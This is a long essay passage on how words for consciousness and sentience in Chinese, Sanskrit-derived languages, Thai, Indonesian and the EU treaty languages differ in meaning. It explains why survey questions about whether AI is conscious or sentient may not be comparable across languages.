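| Korean | uisigi itda | uisikhada | jauisik | uisik | yangsim |

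### A compulsory course

Chinese undergraduates in every subject take a course on the basic principles of Marxism. The Communist Party's publicity department and the education ministry organise the revision of the course textbook. If the course teaches that *yishi* is by definition human, graduates could answer the question "Does AI have *yishi*?" without thinking about AI.

The course does teach this. The textbook's 2018 edition defines *yishi* as a function and property of the human brain and a subjective image of the objective world. It traces the development of *yishi* from the capacity of all matter to react, through the responses of simple organisms to stimuli and the sensation and psychology of higher animals, to human *yishi*. In this account, labour played the decisive part in the last step, and language helped. The textbook defines matter as whatever exists independently of human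 *yishi* and can be reflected in it. Its definition of *yishi* thus combines two of Qiu's uses, *yishi* as the opposite of matter and as the human level of the mind.

On this account, higher animals have *ganjue* but no *yishi*, so a student who writes in an exam that dogs have no *yishi* is not denying that dogs feel pain. The same student can say that a chatbot has no *yishi* simply because it has no human brain, which leaves open whether the chatbot feels anything. The Chinese student may be expressing only a view about what *yishi* means, whereas an American who says that ChatGPT is not conscious is usually expressing a view about ChatGPT.

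The 2021 edition added a short subsection called "*Yishi* and artificial intelligence". *《马克思主义基本原理（2021年版）》修订说明和教学建议* (2021), a note to teachers that Liu Jianjun wrote on behalf of the writing team, explains that the subsection treats AI as a special expression of the active power of human *yishi*. In the course, this active power means people's ability to make plans and change the world according to them. On this view, a chatbot displays its makers' *yishi*, much as a bridge displays its engineers'. The subsection also stresses that AI cannot replace human intelligence. Liu hoped the topic would make students more interested in the course, and kept the treatment brief because the technology was changing so fast.

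Marxist materialism does not by itself rule out *yishi* in machines. If *yishi* arose when matter became organised in a particular way, other matter might one day be organised similarly, and a materialist has less reason than most people to insist that the matter be biological. The chapter excludes machines because its definition mentions the human brain and because it ties *yishi* to human labour and social life. A student could accept the rest of the chapter and still answer that machines can have *yishi*.

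There is no good evidence of how much the course affects people's answers. Many students presumably forget the definition after the exam, and all of them also know the everyday uses of *yishi*. A pollster could find out by asking whether dogs feel pain and whether they have *yishi*. Respondents who say that dogs feel pain but have no *yishi* are probably using something like the textbook's definition, so the pollster can learn little from their answers about AI.

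### Chinese writing on AI and yishi in 2025 and 2026

The debate about whether AI has *yishi* became livelier after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, as the philosopher Wei Yidong (2025) observes in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("Which way for the development of AI?"). Scholars have since argued on quite different grounds that AI does not have *yishi*, though some leave open whether it someday could.

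Liu Weibing, of the School of Marxism at Fudan University, comes closest to the textbook in *人工智能会生成意识形态吗？* (2025) ("Will artificial intelligence generate ideology?"). The Chinese for "ideology" is *yishi xingtai*, literally "form of *yishi*", so his title also raises the question of whether AI can have *yishi*. He follows Marx in holding that *yishi* belongs to human beings and arises from their practical life in society, so he grants AI only "*yishi*" in quotation marks. When a chatbot writes an essay, he argues, the real author is what Marx called the collective worker, in this case the people who labelled the data and the engineers who designed the algorithms. They divide up mental labour as factory workers once divided up manual labour.

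This is a good description of how companies build chatbots, and it explains why the output reflects the opinions of the society that produced it. It doesn't settle whether the finished system has experiences of its own, since children also get their language and most of their opinions from other people. Liu Weibing also argues that AI output is statistically determined and so leaves no room for intuition or sudden insight, but chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. He allows that three more exotic methods, such as growing networks of living neurons, have some chance of producing real *yishi*, which would be impossible if *yishi* were human strictly by definition.

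The philosopher Zhai Zhenming also answers no in *人工智能为何没有意识* (2026) ("Why artificial intelligence lacks consciousness"), but without relying on Marx's definition. Zhai takes *yishi* to have two cores, subjective experience and a biological basis, and uses thought experiments familiar from Western philosophy. These include the "philosophical zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, and John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. These cases make it plausible that a machine could talk well without feeling anything. They don't show that every machine that talks well feels nothing, so the conclusion depends mostly on the claim about biology. Zhai also says that AI lacks self-awareness and makes no creative breakthroughs, but the claim about breakthroughs concerns performance, and newer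 systems have already done much to undermine it.

In *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness", 2025), an essay for general readers, the Peking University computer scientist Lin Zuoquan defines *yishi* as *juezhi* together with subjective experience. Noticing that you are reading these words is *juezhi*, which someone under a general anaesthetic lacks. The sourness of a lemon is subjective experience, which he explains as a *ganshou* that no physical description can fully convey. Using this definition, Lin says that present AI has no *yishi* and will not acquire it within ten years, but he leaves open whether it ever could. He accepts that attention, working memory and the ability to report on oneself may be necessary for *yishi*, but argues that no list of such functions has been shown to be enough.

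Lin includes subjective experience in his definition, but then considers, as a hypothesis, a "machine *yishi*" that lacks it. This would function like human *yishi* and arise by itself in a sufficiently intelligent system, but it would feel nothing. Wei Yidong describes a related category between AI "without *xin*" (heart or mind) and machine-*yishi* systems "with *xin*". A respondent with a similar idea in mind could say that AI has *yishi* without making any claim about pleasure or pain.

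Chinese specialists, like English-speaking ones, deal with such ambiguities by adding adjectives. *人工智能意识前沿* ("Frontiers of AI *yishi*", 2026), a strategy note from ShanghaiTech University, discusses "subjective *yishi*" and finds no firm evidence that current models have "phenomenal *yishi*". It treats the models' inner workings as a separate and more urgent matter, citing 171 representations of emotions that the American company Anthropic found to affect a model's behaviour.

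Chinese technical terms for consciousness are not yet fixed. Zhai translates qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as *ganshouzhi*, while Lin uses the shorter *ganzhi*. Both writers distinguish phenomenal consciousness from "access consciousness", information that a person can use in reasoning and speech. Zhai translates "access" as *fangwen*, the word for visiting a website, and Lin as *cunqu*, which means storing and retrieving data, as a computer does. Neither translation of "access" would help much in a questionnaire for the public.

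Lin also mentions a study in which 67% of the public thought that ChatGPT had *yishi*, but he does not say what language they answered in. If it was English, as seems likely, *yishi* is Lin's translation and they said nothing about *yishi* itself.

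## Words derived from Sanskrit

Chinese Buddhists translated *mano-vijñāna* into Chinese, while Thai and Indonesian speakers more often borrowed such terms from Sanskrit or from Pali, the related language of the Theravāda Buddhist scriptures. Hindi and Bengali writers have also borrowed from Sanskrit for centuries. A pollster in Delhi, Dhaka or Bangkok can therefore choose among words with a long history in the philosophy of mind, but that history is a poor guide to what people now mean by them. *Vijñāna*, the Buddhist term that scholars usually translate as "consciousness", means "science" in modern Hindi and Bengali and "soul" in Thai.

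### The self as a witness

The general Sanskrit word for consciousness is *cit* (pronounced "chit"), and *caitanya* is an abstract noun from the same root. Hyperlogos' *conscience*, an online text on Indian theories of consciousness, uses *cit* for consciousness itself and *jñāna* for particular cognitions, such as noticing that the kettle is boiling. In Advaita Vedānta, one of the main schools of Hindu philosophy, *cit* is the true self and does not change with what a person notices.

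Much of this picture came from an older school, Sāṃkhya. Dreyfus and Thompson (2012), in *Asian Perspectives*, explain that in Sāṃkhya philosophy the self only witnesses. The intellect, *buddhi*, tells objects apart, but it is made of matter and is unconscious by itself. A person becomes aware of something when the intellect reflects the self's light onto it, much as a projector's light turns film into a picture. Śaṅkara, the best-known Advaita philosopher, rejected Sāṃkhya's division of the world into matter and selves but kept its account of the mind.

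People who hold the Sāṃkhya view have little reason to treat clever behaviour as a sign of consciousness, since they believe the two have different sources even in humans. The Hindi for "artificial intelligence", *kritrim buddhimattā*, contains *buddhi*, which a Sāṃkhya philosopher might find apt for a material thing that sorts and distinguishes without consciousness. But most survey respondents in Delhi will simply hear the ordinary word for intelligence.

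### Tasting a piece of chocolate

Buddhists denied that a self witnesses experience, so they explained experience through its parts. The Abhidharma, a body of Buddhist texts that began as lists, describes these parts in detail. Dreyfus and Thompson give the example of someone tasting chocolate. An English speaker would say only that this person is conscious of a delicious piece of chocolate. Vasubandhu, an Abhidharma philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, would have used several terms, which the table applies to this example.

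| Term | Usual translation | With the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| *vijñāna*, also *citta* | consciousness, awareness | A sweet taste is present |
| *vedanā* | feeling tone | The taste is pleasant |
| *saṃjñā* | recognition, discernment | It is chocolate, and the Swiss kind |
| *manasikāra* | attention | The mind turns to the taste and away from the radio |
| *cetanā* | intention | The mind approaches the taste with a motive, such as wanting more |
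| *smṛti* (Pali *sati*) | mindfulness | The taster stays with the taste instead of drifting off |

*Citta* can also mean the mind in general. Dreyfus and Thompson follow a list of 51 "mental factors" that qualify awareness. Every mental state includes feeling tone, recognition, attention, intention, and contact between the sense and its object. Mindfulness occurs only when the mind holds something clearly and steadily. Intention (*cetanā*) determines whether a mental state is virtuous. But Garfield (2014), in *Engaging Buddhism*, notes that *cetanā* can also mean merely being directed at an object, in the sense of registering or responding to it. Garfield sees no obvious difference between that and a thermostat's relation to the temperature of a room.

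*Vedanā* is the closest of these terms to "sentience" in the narrow sense, although its root means "know" and is related to German *wissen* and Danish *vide*. *Vedanā* includes neutral feelings as well as pleasant and unpleasant ones. So by the Abhidharma account, a system that has visual experiences but never likes or minds any of them would have *vedanā*, always neutral, without being sentient in the narrow sense.

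A factory sensor that separates milk chocolate from dark does something like *saṃjñā*. An English speaker can easily say that the sensor recognises the chocolate and experiences nothing. An Abhidharma philosopher would have found this harder to say, because *saṃjñā* is an aspect of a mental state and occurs together with awareness and feeling. If the sensor has no mental states, it doesn't have *saṃjñā*, however well it sorts.

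### Whether *vijñāna* means consciousness

Galloway (1980), in *A Yogacara Analysis of the Mind*, rejects the usual translation of *vijñāna* as "consciousness". He argues from Vasubandhu and a later commentator that *vijñāna* grasps only the bare object. Somebody can see blue before recognising it as blue. The seeing is *vijñāna* and the recognising is *saṃjñā*, so Galloway translates *vijñāna* as "perception", in German *Wahrnehmung* rather than *Bewusstsein*. He keeps "consciousness" for *manas*, which Buddhists associated with the illusion of having a self, because he thinks the English word always involves an idea of selfhood.

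That last claim is too strong, because a nurse who calls a newborn conscious is not saying that it has an idea of itself. "Perception" is also an awkward translation of *mano-vijñāna*, the awareness of thoughts and memories. Galloway has to translate this as "consciousness-perception", which is not much better.

A contributor to *How would you translate vinnana?*, a discussion on a forum about early Buddhist texts, objects to "consciousness" for a different reason. *Vijñāna* names an activity, a kind of knowing that picks out objects, while the English ending "-ness" leads people to think of consciousness as a thing. The contributor prefers "discrimination". On this account, when someone blows a conch shell, *saṃjñā* is knowing that one is hearing a sound, and *vijñāna* is knowing that somebody is blowing a conch. This is nearly the reverse of Galloway's division, in which *vijñāna* is the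 bare hearing. Garfield also puts *vijñāna* late in the process, after feeling and recognition have shaped what a person perceives. The critics agree that "consciousness" is misleading, but their proposed replacements describe opposite ends of the same act of perception.

Fainting poses a more serious problem for translating *vijñāna* as "consciousness". Philosophers of the Yogācāra school, including Asaṅga, added a "store-consciousness", *ālaya-vijñāna*, that holds a person's habits and tendencies and continues beneath everything the person notices. Waldron (2023), in *A Buddhist Theory of Unconscious Mind*, describes it as an explicit notion of unconscious mental processes. According to Dreyfus and Thompson, one can notice or infer its presence in special circumstances such as fainting. A person who is unconscious in the medical sense therefore still has a *vijñāna*, which a literal translation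 would call a consciousness. Study Buddhism's glossary entry for *consciousness* says that the Sanskrit term has "nothing to do with" the Western contrast between conscious and unconscious. It then gives *Bewusstsein*, *conscience* and *coscienza* as translations, and a French reader could also take *conscience* in its moral sense.

Garfield's complaint is broader. Besides *vijñāna*, Sanskrit has words for perceptual awareness, for awareness of what is immediately present and for attention to one's own current state. Translators can reasonably use "consciousness" for each of them, so a reader of the English may suppose that Indian authors were all discussing the same thing.

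Some scholars translate *vijñāna* as "consciousness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind in Indian Buddhist Philosophy* (2009) does so even though it defines the term, after Vasubandhu, as the bare apprehension of each object. The English monk Ñāṇavīra gives a reason for this translation in a note titled *Viññāṇa* (the Pali form of the word). He understands *viññāṇa* as presence, so "consciousness of a pain" means that a pain is there for someone. "Discrimination" would miss this meaning, since a throbbing tooth hurts whether or not the person distinguishes it from anything else. Buddhadharma's *Consciousness Is Perfectly Clear*, an extract from a compendium of Indian Buddhist classics, likewise uses "mind or consciousness" for inner experience, including pleasant and painful feelings.

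Evan Thompson's reply to Garfield, *Sellarsian Buddhism*, somewhat supports the defenders. Thompson argues that Yogācāra philosophers, like European phenomenologists, thought that being aware of anything includes a feeling of being aware. They were therefore interested in something close to phenomenal consciousness. However, they called this feeling *svasaṃvedana*, a term related to *vedanā*. Thompson shows that the topic existed in India, but not that *vijñāna* was the word for it.

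"Consciousness" seems the best single English word for the six ordinary kinds of *vijñāna*, if readers take it to mean consciousness *of* something. It is only a partial equivalent, and it does not fit the store-consciousness. A Thai or Bengali translator who looks up "consciousness" while translating a survey may well find *vijñāna* and assume that its modern form will work in the question.

### Hindi and Bengali

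The next table shows what has become of the Buddhist terms.

| Sanskrit | Buddhist sense | Hindi and Bengali | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vijñāna* | awareness of an object | science | *winyan*: soul, spirit |
| *vedanā* | feeling tone | pain, anguish | *wetthana*: feeling (in Buddhism), pity |
| *saṃjñā* | recognition | noun (Hindi), definition (Bengali) | *sanya*: promise, contract |
| *cetanā* | intention | consciousness, awareness | *chettana*: intention |
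| *citta* | mind | mind (mostly literary) | *chit*: mind |
| *smṛti*, *sati* | mindfulness | memory | *sati*: presence of mind, consciousness |

A survey item that asked in Hindi whether a machine has *vedanā* would be about pain alone, leaving out the pleasant and neutral feelings that made the term useful to Vasubandhu. The row for *cetanā* is the most likely to mislead, because its Hindi and Bengali forms look like the right translation but its Thai form has another meaning. Sanskrit authors outside Buddhism had used *cetanā* for consciousness, and Hindi and Bengali speakers follow them. Thai speakers kept the Buddhist meaning, and Thai lawyers use *chettana* for criminal intent.

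Hindi *cetnā* and Bengali *cetanā* are the usual words for consciousness in psychology textbooks. They also have a public sense, rather like Japanese *ishiki*. Hindi newspapers write about political *cetnā*, and politicians in Bangladesh appeal to the *cetanā*, or spirit, of the 1971 Liberation War. The related adjective *cetan* is often paired with *jaṛ*, "inert", as in the remark that everything in the world is either *cetan* or *jaṛ*. A respondent thinking of this pair could deny that a computer has *cetnā* just because it is an inanimate object.

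Hyperlogos gives *caitanya* as the modern Hindi and Bengali word for consciousness. Both languages have it, but it is a learned word, and many Bengalis will think first of Caitanya, a Hindu saint born in 1486.

Hindi speakers normally use *hosh*, a word from Persian, for being awake. A patient who faints is *behosh* and is in *hosh* again after coming round. *Hosh* also means having one's wits about one, so "come into *hosh*" can be a rebuke, like the German phrase about coming to one's *Besinnung*. Asking whether a chatbot is in *hosh* would suggest that it had fainted or been drinking. Bengali speakers have a form of the same word. They can also describe someone who has fainted as *ajñān*, which literally means "without knowledge" and in Hindi means ignorance, much as the French speak of losing *connaissance*.

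Persian words are no more reliable than Sanskrit ones for carrying a meaning from one language to another. In Persian itself, *hush* usually means intelligence, and artificial intelligence is *hush-e masnu'i*. If the Hindi question were put into Persian by changing only the grammar, a reader in Tehran would be asked whether artificial intelligence is intelligent.

Urdu speakers share most of their everyday vocabulary with Hindi speakers, but their formal word for consciousness is *shuūr*, from Arabic. It can also mean good sense, and a person who is *be-shuūr* lacks manners. Urdu speakers may therefore be more likely than Hindi speakers to say that a polite chatbot is conscious.

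### Thai *winyan*, *sati* and *chit samnuek*

Thai *winyan* comes from Pali *viññāṇa*. The Thai scholar Rajadhon, in *The Khwan and Its Ceremonies*, calls it the modern Thai word for soul and says the Lao, Shan, Burmese, Mon and Cambodian peoples use the same word with the same meaning. Before Buddhism arrived, these peoples believed in spirits that live in the body. In Thai belief, this spirit, the *khwan*, flies off when a child is frightened, and its absence can make the child ill. Buddhism denies that anyone has a permanent soul, and Rajadhon suggests that people began using the Buddhist term to mean soul as a compromise between the new teaching and the old belief.

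The older belief extended beyond living things. Rajadhon describes a *khwan* in elephants and buffaloes, as well as in house posts, bullock carts and cities. *Winyan* can also belong to objects. A vocabulary note in the Bangkok Post explains "animism" to Thai learners of English as the belief that there is *winyan* in nature and the universe.

Thai respondents asked whether AI has *winyan* could therefore take the question to be about whether a machine has a soul, or whether a spirit lives in it. A monk who knows Pali might still answer about awareness of objects, but most respondents presumably would not. A "no" from them would leave open whether they think a machine sees, feels or suffers. A "yes" would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from someone impressed by a chatbot or from someone who would say an old tree has *winyan* too.

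The Thai term for loss of consciousness is *kan mot sati*, literally "running out of *sati*", according to ConceptNet, an online database of words. Wiktionary lists the meanings of the noun *sati* as sense, memory, presence of mind, consciousness and conscience.

In *Mindfulness or Sati?* (2021), the anthropologist Julia Cassaniti reports asking 720 people in Thailand, Myanmar and Sri Lanka about *sati*, which English speakers usually call mindfulness. One of the most common Thai definitions was *ru tua*, a bodily awareness of oneself in space. Many Thais also connected *sati* with memory. One monk said he would need it to recognise Cassaniti if they met again. *Sati* can also mean sanity. A friend of hers in a Chiang Mai psychiatric hospital said that he and the other patients were there because they had no *sati*. Americans in the same study spoke more about the present moment and being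 happy.

These meanings fit chatbots rather well, which is a problem because someone could say that a chatbot has *sati* without believing that it feels anything. A chatbot that recalls last week's conversation and stays calm when users insult it could seem to have more *sati* than most people. One that contradicts itself and invents a court case could seem to have lost its *sati* in the hospital sense.

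The remaining candidate is *chit samnuek*. *Chit* is *citta*, and *samnuek* means to realise something, often something one regrets. Psychologists use the compound for the conscious part of the mind, as opposed to the subconscious, so it seems to suit a technical translation. It also means a sense of responsibility, and Thais say that people who throw litter from a car have no *chit samnuek*. A translator who chooses this word avoids mentioning the soul but introduces a moral meaning, as French *conscience* does.

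### Indonesian and Javanese

Indonesian *jiwa* comes from Sanskrit *jīva*, "living being", and means soul, life or psyche, with similar meanings in Javanese. A *rumah sakit jiwa* is a psychiatric hospital, and officials count a town's inhabitants in *jiwa*, as English speakers once counted souls. Asking whether an AI has *jiwa* would also raise questions about religion and life, so an atheist who believes that machines can suffer might still say no.

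*Rasa* comes from a Sanskrit word for juice, taste and the emotional flavour of a poem or play. In Indonesian it means both taste and feeling, so *rasa sakit* is pain and *rasa ayam* is chicken flavour. Food can therefore have *rasa* without experiencing anything. The derived noun *perasaan*, "feelings", excludes flavour but leans towards emotion. Javanese speakers also use *rasa* for intuition and for the inner meaning of a text or gesture. A Javanese respondent could reasonably doubt that a chatbot has *rasa* because its condolences sound hollow, which is a judgement more about tact than about experience.

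The usual Indonesian word for consciousness is *kesadaran*. Its base, *sadar*, means awake or aware and is probably a native Malay word; the prefix and suffix are certainly Malay. Indonesian also uses *kesadaran* for the Buddhist term *vijñāna*, the source of the Thai word for soul. A hospital patient can be *sadar*, and so can someone who realises that it is late. Officials who hope for more *kesadaran* among taxpayers mean a willingness to pay, so the word also has the sense of duty found in *chit samnuek*. Even so, *kesadaran* is a closer match for "consciousness" than *jiwa* or *rasa*.

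## Sentience, a word with few exact equivalents

All the languages discussed so far have at least one established word for "consciousness", even if that word also means other things. "Sentience" is harder to translate, but European governments had to translate it when they agreed a treaty that calls animals sentient beings. The treaty now exists in two dozen languages.

### From feeling to intelligence

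"Sentient" comes from *sentiens*, "feeling", a form of the Latin verb *sentire*, which also meant "to perceive" and "to hold an opinion". Eighteenth-century philosophers used the idea of sentience to separate the capacity to feel from the capacity to think, according to *L'usage en français du mot anglais « sentience » est-il pertinent ?* (Le Bars, Milhaud and Rousseau, 2018), an opinion for the French Veterinary Academy.

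The word "sentience" took longer to catch on. In 1789, in probably the most famous footnote in animal ethics, Jeremy Bentham asked whether the number of legs "a sensitive being" has is reason enough to abandon it to a tormentor. *La loi britannique de 2022 sur la sentience animale* (Glanert, 2022) quotes the passage and translates the phrase as *être sensible*. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to make "sentience" the usual shorthand for the capacity to suffer or enjoy things.

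Some animal scientists have since widened the term again. The Cambridge biologist Donald Broom defines a sentient being as one that can to some extent judge how others behave, remember its own actions and their consequences, and weigh risks against rewards, and that has some feelings and some awareness. Le Bars and colleagues think this definition fits only humans and probably the great apes, although Broom credits fish and crabs with feelings such as pain. The length of the list matters for chatbots, because a chatbot can comment on a user's behaviour, refer back to its own earlier answer and list the risks of a plan. It therefore does fairly well on the first three criteria, but whether it has feelings or awareness remains disputed.

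Science fiction writers gave "sentient" another meaning, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines in its entry *sentient adj* as "sapient; intelligent". The entry notes that the Oxford English Dictionary has only senses to do with feeling or sensation. Its earliest quotation, from the magazine *Punch* in 1920, describes an imagined man "full of sentient wisdom as an elephant". In a 1932 story by John Wyndham, a green rectangle seen from the air is so regular that it suggests "the work of sentient creatures". The regularity is evidence that its makers could plan, but hardly that they could feel pain. The dictionary also records "sentience" as a noun for an intelligent being by 1947, and "a sentient" by 1965.

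In a 1991 novel, someone says of a speaker, "He sounds almost sentient." People now say much the same about chatbots, usually because the text seems clever. An English speaker who learned the word from novels and television may therefore call a chatbot sentient without thinking it can suffer. If a translator chooses a word for pleasure and pain, it rules out this looser meaning. The translated question is then clearer than the English one, but the answers to the two are not comparable.

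### Article 13

In 1997 the member states of the European Union added a protocol on the welfare of animals "as sentient beings" to the Treaty of Amsterdam. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009, moved the idea into the main text as Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article requires the Union and its members to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" when they make policy on farming, fisheries, transport, research and a few other matters, "since animals are sentient beings". EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) lists 24 language versions. All are equally authentic, so in law none is the original.

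Seven of them describe animals as follows.

| Language | Words in Article 13 | Literal meaning | What the words suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | sentient beings | feeling beings | Feeling, but to many readers also intelligence |
| French | êtres sensibles | sensitive beings | Reacting to things, or being easily moved |
| Spanish | seres sensibles | sensitive beings | Much the same as the French |
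| German | fühlende Wesen | feeling beings | Touch and emotion, in everyday words |
| Italian | esseri senzienti | sentient beings | A learned word for having sensations |
| Dutch | wezens met gevoel | beings with feeling | Emotion, and perhaps tenderness |
| Polish | istot zdolnych do odczuwania | beings capable of feeling | A capacity, whether or not in use |

French *sensible* has the widest range. Glanert notes that eyes can be *sensibles* to sunlight. The Larousse dictionary, which Le Bars and colleagues quote, defines the adjective both as able to have perceptions and sensations and as quick to feel emotions, especially pity. The word also applies to instruments such as kitchen scales. A French respondent might agree that a voice assistant is *sensible* because it has a good microphone, or disagree because its sympathy sounds false. Spanish *sensible* raises the same difficulty. Agroportal,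 a Portuguese farming news site, uses *seres sensíveis* when it paraphrases the article.

The German phrase in Universität Trier's *Vertrag ueber die Arbeitsweise der Europaeischen Union* contains the ordinary verb *fühlen*, which has most of the ambiguities of "feel". The Polish version, which Stokłosa (2018) reproduces, is the only one of the seven that explicitly refers to a capacity to feel. A cow under anaesthetic, for example, still has that capacity but is not feeling anything at the time. Nobody would deny it protection in Germany on that ground, though a philosopher might prefer the Polish wording. Polish writers do not always keep the distinction, and the Polish abstract of an article by Kubíková shortens the phrase to *istoty czujące*, "feeling beings".

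Italian *senziente* looks most like the English word, and it lacks the associations with hearing that *sentire* has. Germanò's *L'art. 13 TFUE e la tutela degli animali come esseri senzienti* (2021) explains it to fellow lawyers as being capable of sensations, of feeling pleasure and pain. The noun is not settled. Zanini uses *senzienza* in *Il diritto e la coscienza animale*, while others use *senzietà*. Dutch avoids learned words. A Belgian legal text on the protection of animals, quoted in Boeddhistisch Dagblad's *dierenwelzijn*, uses *wezens met gevoel* ("beings with feeling"), but *met gevoel* can also mean "expressively", as when a pianist plays *met gevoel*.

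### What the lawyers argue about

The semiotician Astrid Guillaume calls *êtres sensibles* in the Amsterdam protocol "an analytical and translation error" and says it should read *êtres sentients* (Guillaume (2019), in *Animal sentience*). Glanert agrees that *sensible* does not convey what is specific to "sentient". The French text has the same authority as the English, so calling its wording a translation error is awkward in law. The description may still be historically fair, because Britain strongly supported putting animal sentience into the Lisbon treaty. But French drafters could have taken the phrase from existing French law, which had said since 1976 that every animal is an *être sensible* whose owner must keep it in conditions suited to its species.

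No court appears to have decided a case on the difference between "sentient" and *sensible*. The arguments over Article 13 concern other words. *Ethical impact on EU animal welfare policies* (Tjärnström, 2010) compares "pay full regard" with the phrases that the treaty uses for other goals, such as "must be integrated" and "taken into account". In *Letter to EC on Article 13 TFEU* (2026), members of the European Parliament address the same phrase and warn that the article may become "window-dressing". Others worry that the treaty treats animals as goods as well as sentient beings, and *Sentient beings and tradable products* examines this paradox.

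*Taking Stock of Art. 13 TFEU in EU Agriculture* discusses two rulings by the Grand Chamber of the EU's Court of Justice. One barred meat from animals slaughtered without stunning from carrying the EU's organic logo, and the other allowed member states to require stunning in ritual slaughter. The judges had to weigh animal welfare against religious practice, but no one disputed that sheep feel pain.

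In Germanò's similar example from Italy, the facts of the case matter more than vocabulary. Two hunters had three roe deer in their vehicle, one of them wounded but still alive. In 2020 the Court of Cassation upheld the view that they had committed cruelty by failing to finish it off. The offence was causing needless suffering, under a section of the penal code that Italy had enacted before the Lisbon treaty, so the ruling would have been the same if the treaty had used the word *sensibile*.

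The wording matters little here because Article 13 does not use sentience as a test. It states that animals are sentient and then sets out the duties. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 has the word in its title but does not define it, and instead lists the groups of animals it protects (vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs). If two language versions of Article 13 pointed to different results, the Court of Justice would look to the purpose of the rule, as it does with other discrepancies between languages.

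The survey question "Is ChatGPT sentient?" comes with no list of qualifying machines and no agreed purpose, so respondents have to decide for themselves what "sentient" means, which lawyers can safely leave vague. Courts might face the same problem if a legislature ever protected "sentient systems", because they would have to decide whether a particular machine qualified under the wording in every language of the statute.

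### A new noun in French and two in German

In December 2015, 15 French animal protection associations asked the Académie française to put *sentient* in its dictionary. Guillaume had argued for the noun *sentience* that month in a talk at UNESCO, *Le poids des mots/maux* (2015). She said that no single French word covers sensitivity, emotions and consciousness together, and that the breadth of *sentience* was an advantage. The agriculture ministry's terminology commission asked the Veterinary Academy for advice.

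The vets advised against adopting *sentience*. They called it a *fourre-tout*, a holdall for concepts that should be kept separate, and fairly remarked that it was odd to recommend a word for its many meanings and then promise semantic precision. Their other reasons were more political, as they feared that activists would use the word to argue for the equality of humans and animals, or for giving animals legal personality. They also admitted that neither the treaties nor French law defines *être sensible*, so keeping the old word would not make anything more precise.

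Larousse included the French word *sentience* in its 2020 edition, according to the Société française de zoosémiotique's page *Le Bien-être animal*. Translators into English still treat the older term *sensibilité* as equivalent to "sentience". For example, La Fondation Droit Animal's *Animal Welfare* translates the Civil Code's *êtres vivants doués de sensibilité* ("living beings endowed with *sensibilité*") as "sentient, living beings".

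The noun could be useful to pollsters because it doesn't suggest that a machine merely has sensitive microphones. But Guillaume herself says that few French people outside science and veganism know it. A question that used *sentience* without defining it would be best understood by people who had already thought about animal suffering, and they may well have unusual opinions about machines too.

German writers on animal ethics use *Empfindungsfähigkeit* for the capacity (*Fähigkeit*) to have sensations or feelings, and *Leidensfähigkeit* for the capacity to suffer. The first is close to "sentience" in the broad sense, though it can also cover pleasure and pain. The second is narrower than either English sense because it omits pleasure. A machine that could enjoy chess but could not suffer would be *empfindungsfähig* but not *leidensfähig*. *Leidensfähigkeit* is also used in sport for the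 ability of cyclists, or supporters of unsuccessful football clubs, to endure misery.

German animal protection law uses a third word, *Mitgeschöpf*, or "fellow creature". The word refers to an animal's place with us among created beings, not to any capacity it has. On a religious reading, a machine is not a *Mitgeschöpf*, however much it feels, because people made it.

### Chinese and Japanese choices

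Chinese writers on animal ethics often translate "sentience" as *ganshou nengli* (感受能力) or *ganzhi nengli* (感知能力), where *nengli* means "ability". *Ganshou* refers to how an experience affects the person who has it, so it suits the narrow sense of "sentience" well. *Ganzhi* is closer to "perceiving". The choice makes little difference for animals, since a pig that can perceive its surroundings can also feel pain.

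With machines it makes a large difference, because *ganzhi* is the ordinary engineering term for machine perception. A self-driving car has a *ganzhi* system consisting of cameras, radar and software. A Chinese engineer asked whether AI has *ganzhi nengli* could truthfully say that it has had it for years. Chinese reports on Blake Lemoine's claims about Google's language model often avoided both terms and said that the model had *yishi*, which brings in the meanings that the word has in textbooks and everyday speech. (The *ganzhi* that Lin Zuoquan uses for qualia is yet another word, with a different second character and a different tone.)

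Japanese has no settled equivalent either. Writers on animal ethics may speak of animals that have *kankaku* (感覚), sensation, or write the English word in Japanese syllables as *sentiensu*. *Kankaku* can also mean a knack or a sense of style. *Kanjusei* (感受性), literally "receptivity", usually describes a teenager's impressionability or a patient's susceptibility to a disease. Journalists covering Lemoine's claims used either *ishiki*, "consciousness", or *kanjō*, "emotion", so readers of different newspapers could have come away with different ideas of what he had said.

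### Beings in the round of rebirth

Chinese, Japanese and Tibetan have old terms that translators of Buddhist texts regularly translate as "sentient being". These terms go back to the Sanskrit *sattva* (as in "bodhisattva"), which joins the word for "being" to an ending like "-ness" and refers to a living being.

| Term | Parts | Everyday use today |
|---|---|---|
| Thai *sat*, from *sattva* | none that speakers notice | animal |
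| Chinese *zhongsheng* (众生) | many + living | all living things; ordinary people |
| Chinese *youqing* (有情) | having + feeling | affectionate, in love |
| Tibetan *sems can* | having + mind, in reverse order | animal |

Early Chinese translators used *zhongsheng* for *sattva*. Xuanzang, who brought hundreds of texts back from India in the seventh century, preferred *youqing*, perhaps because *zhongsheng* could seem to include plants. Japanese readers pronounce the two *shujō* and *ujō*. *Youqing* and the Tibetan *sems can* contain words for feeling and mind respectively, so "sentient being" is a reasonable translation of them, but it is a looser translation of *sattva* and *zhongsheng*, whose parts refer to neither.

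It is hard to tell from ordinary animals whether these words name a capacity, because animals both feel and, in Buddhist belief, die and are reborn. Beings that do only one of these are more informative. Buddhist cosmology includes a heaven of "beings without perception", the *asaṃjñi-sattva*. In the Theravāda account, they have bodies but no mental activity for an immense stretch of time, until a perception arises and they fall to another realm. They still count as *sattva* during that time. Tibetans normally contrast *sems can* with buddhas, who are supremely aware but have left the round of rebirth. If *sems can* meant "able to be aware", buddhas would be the best examples of it.

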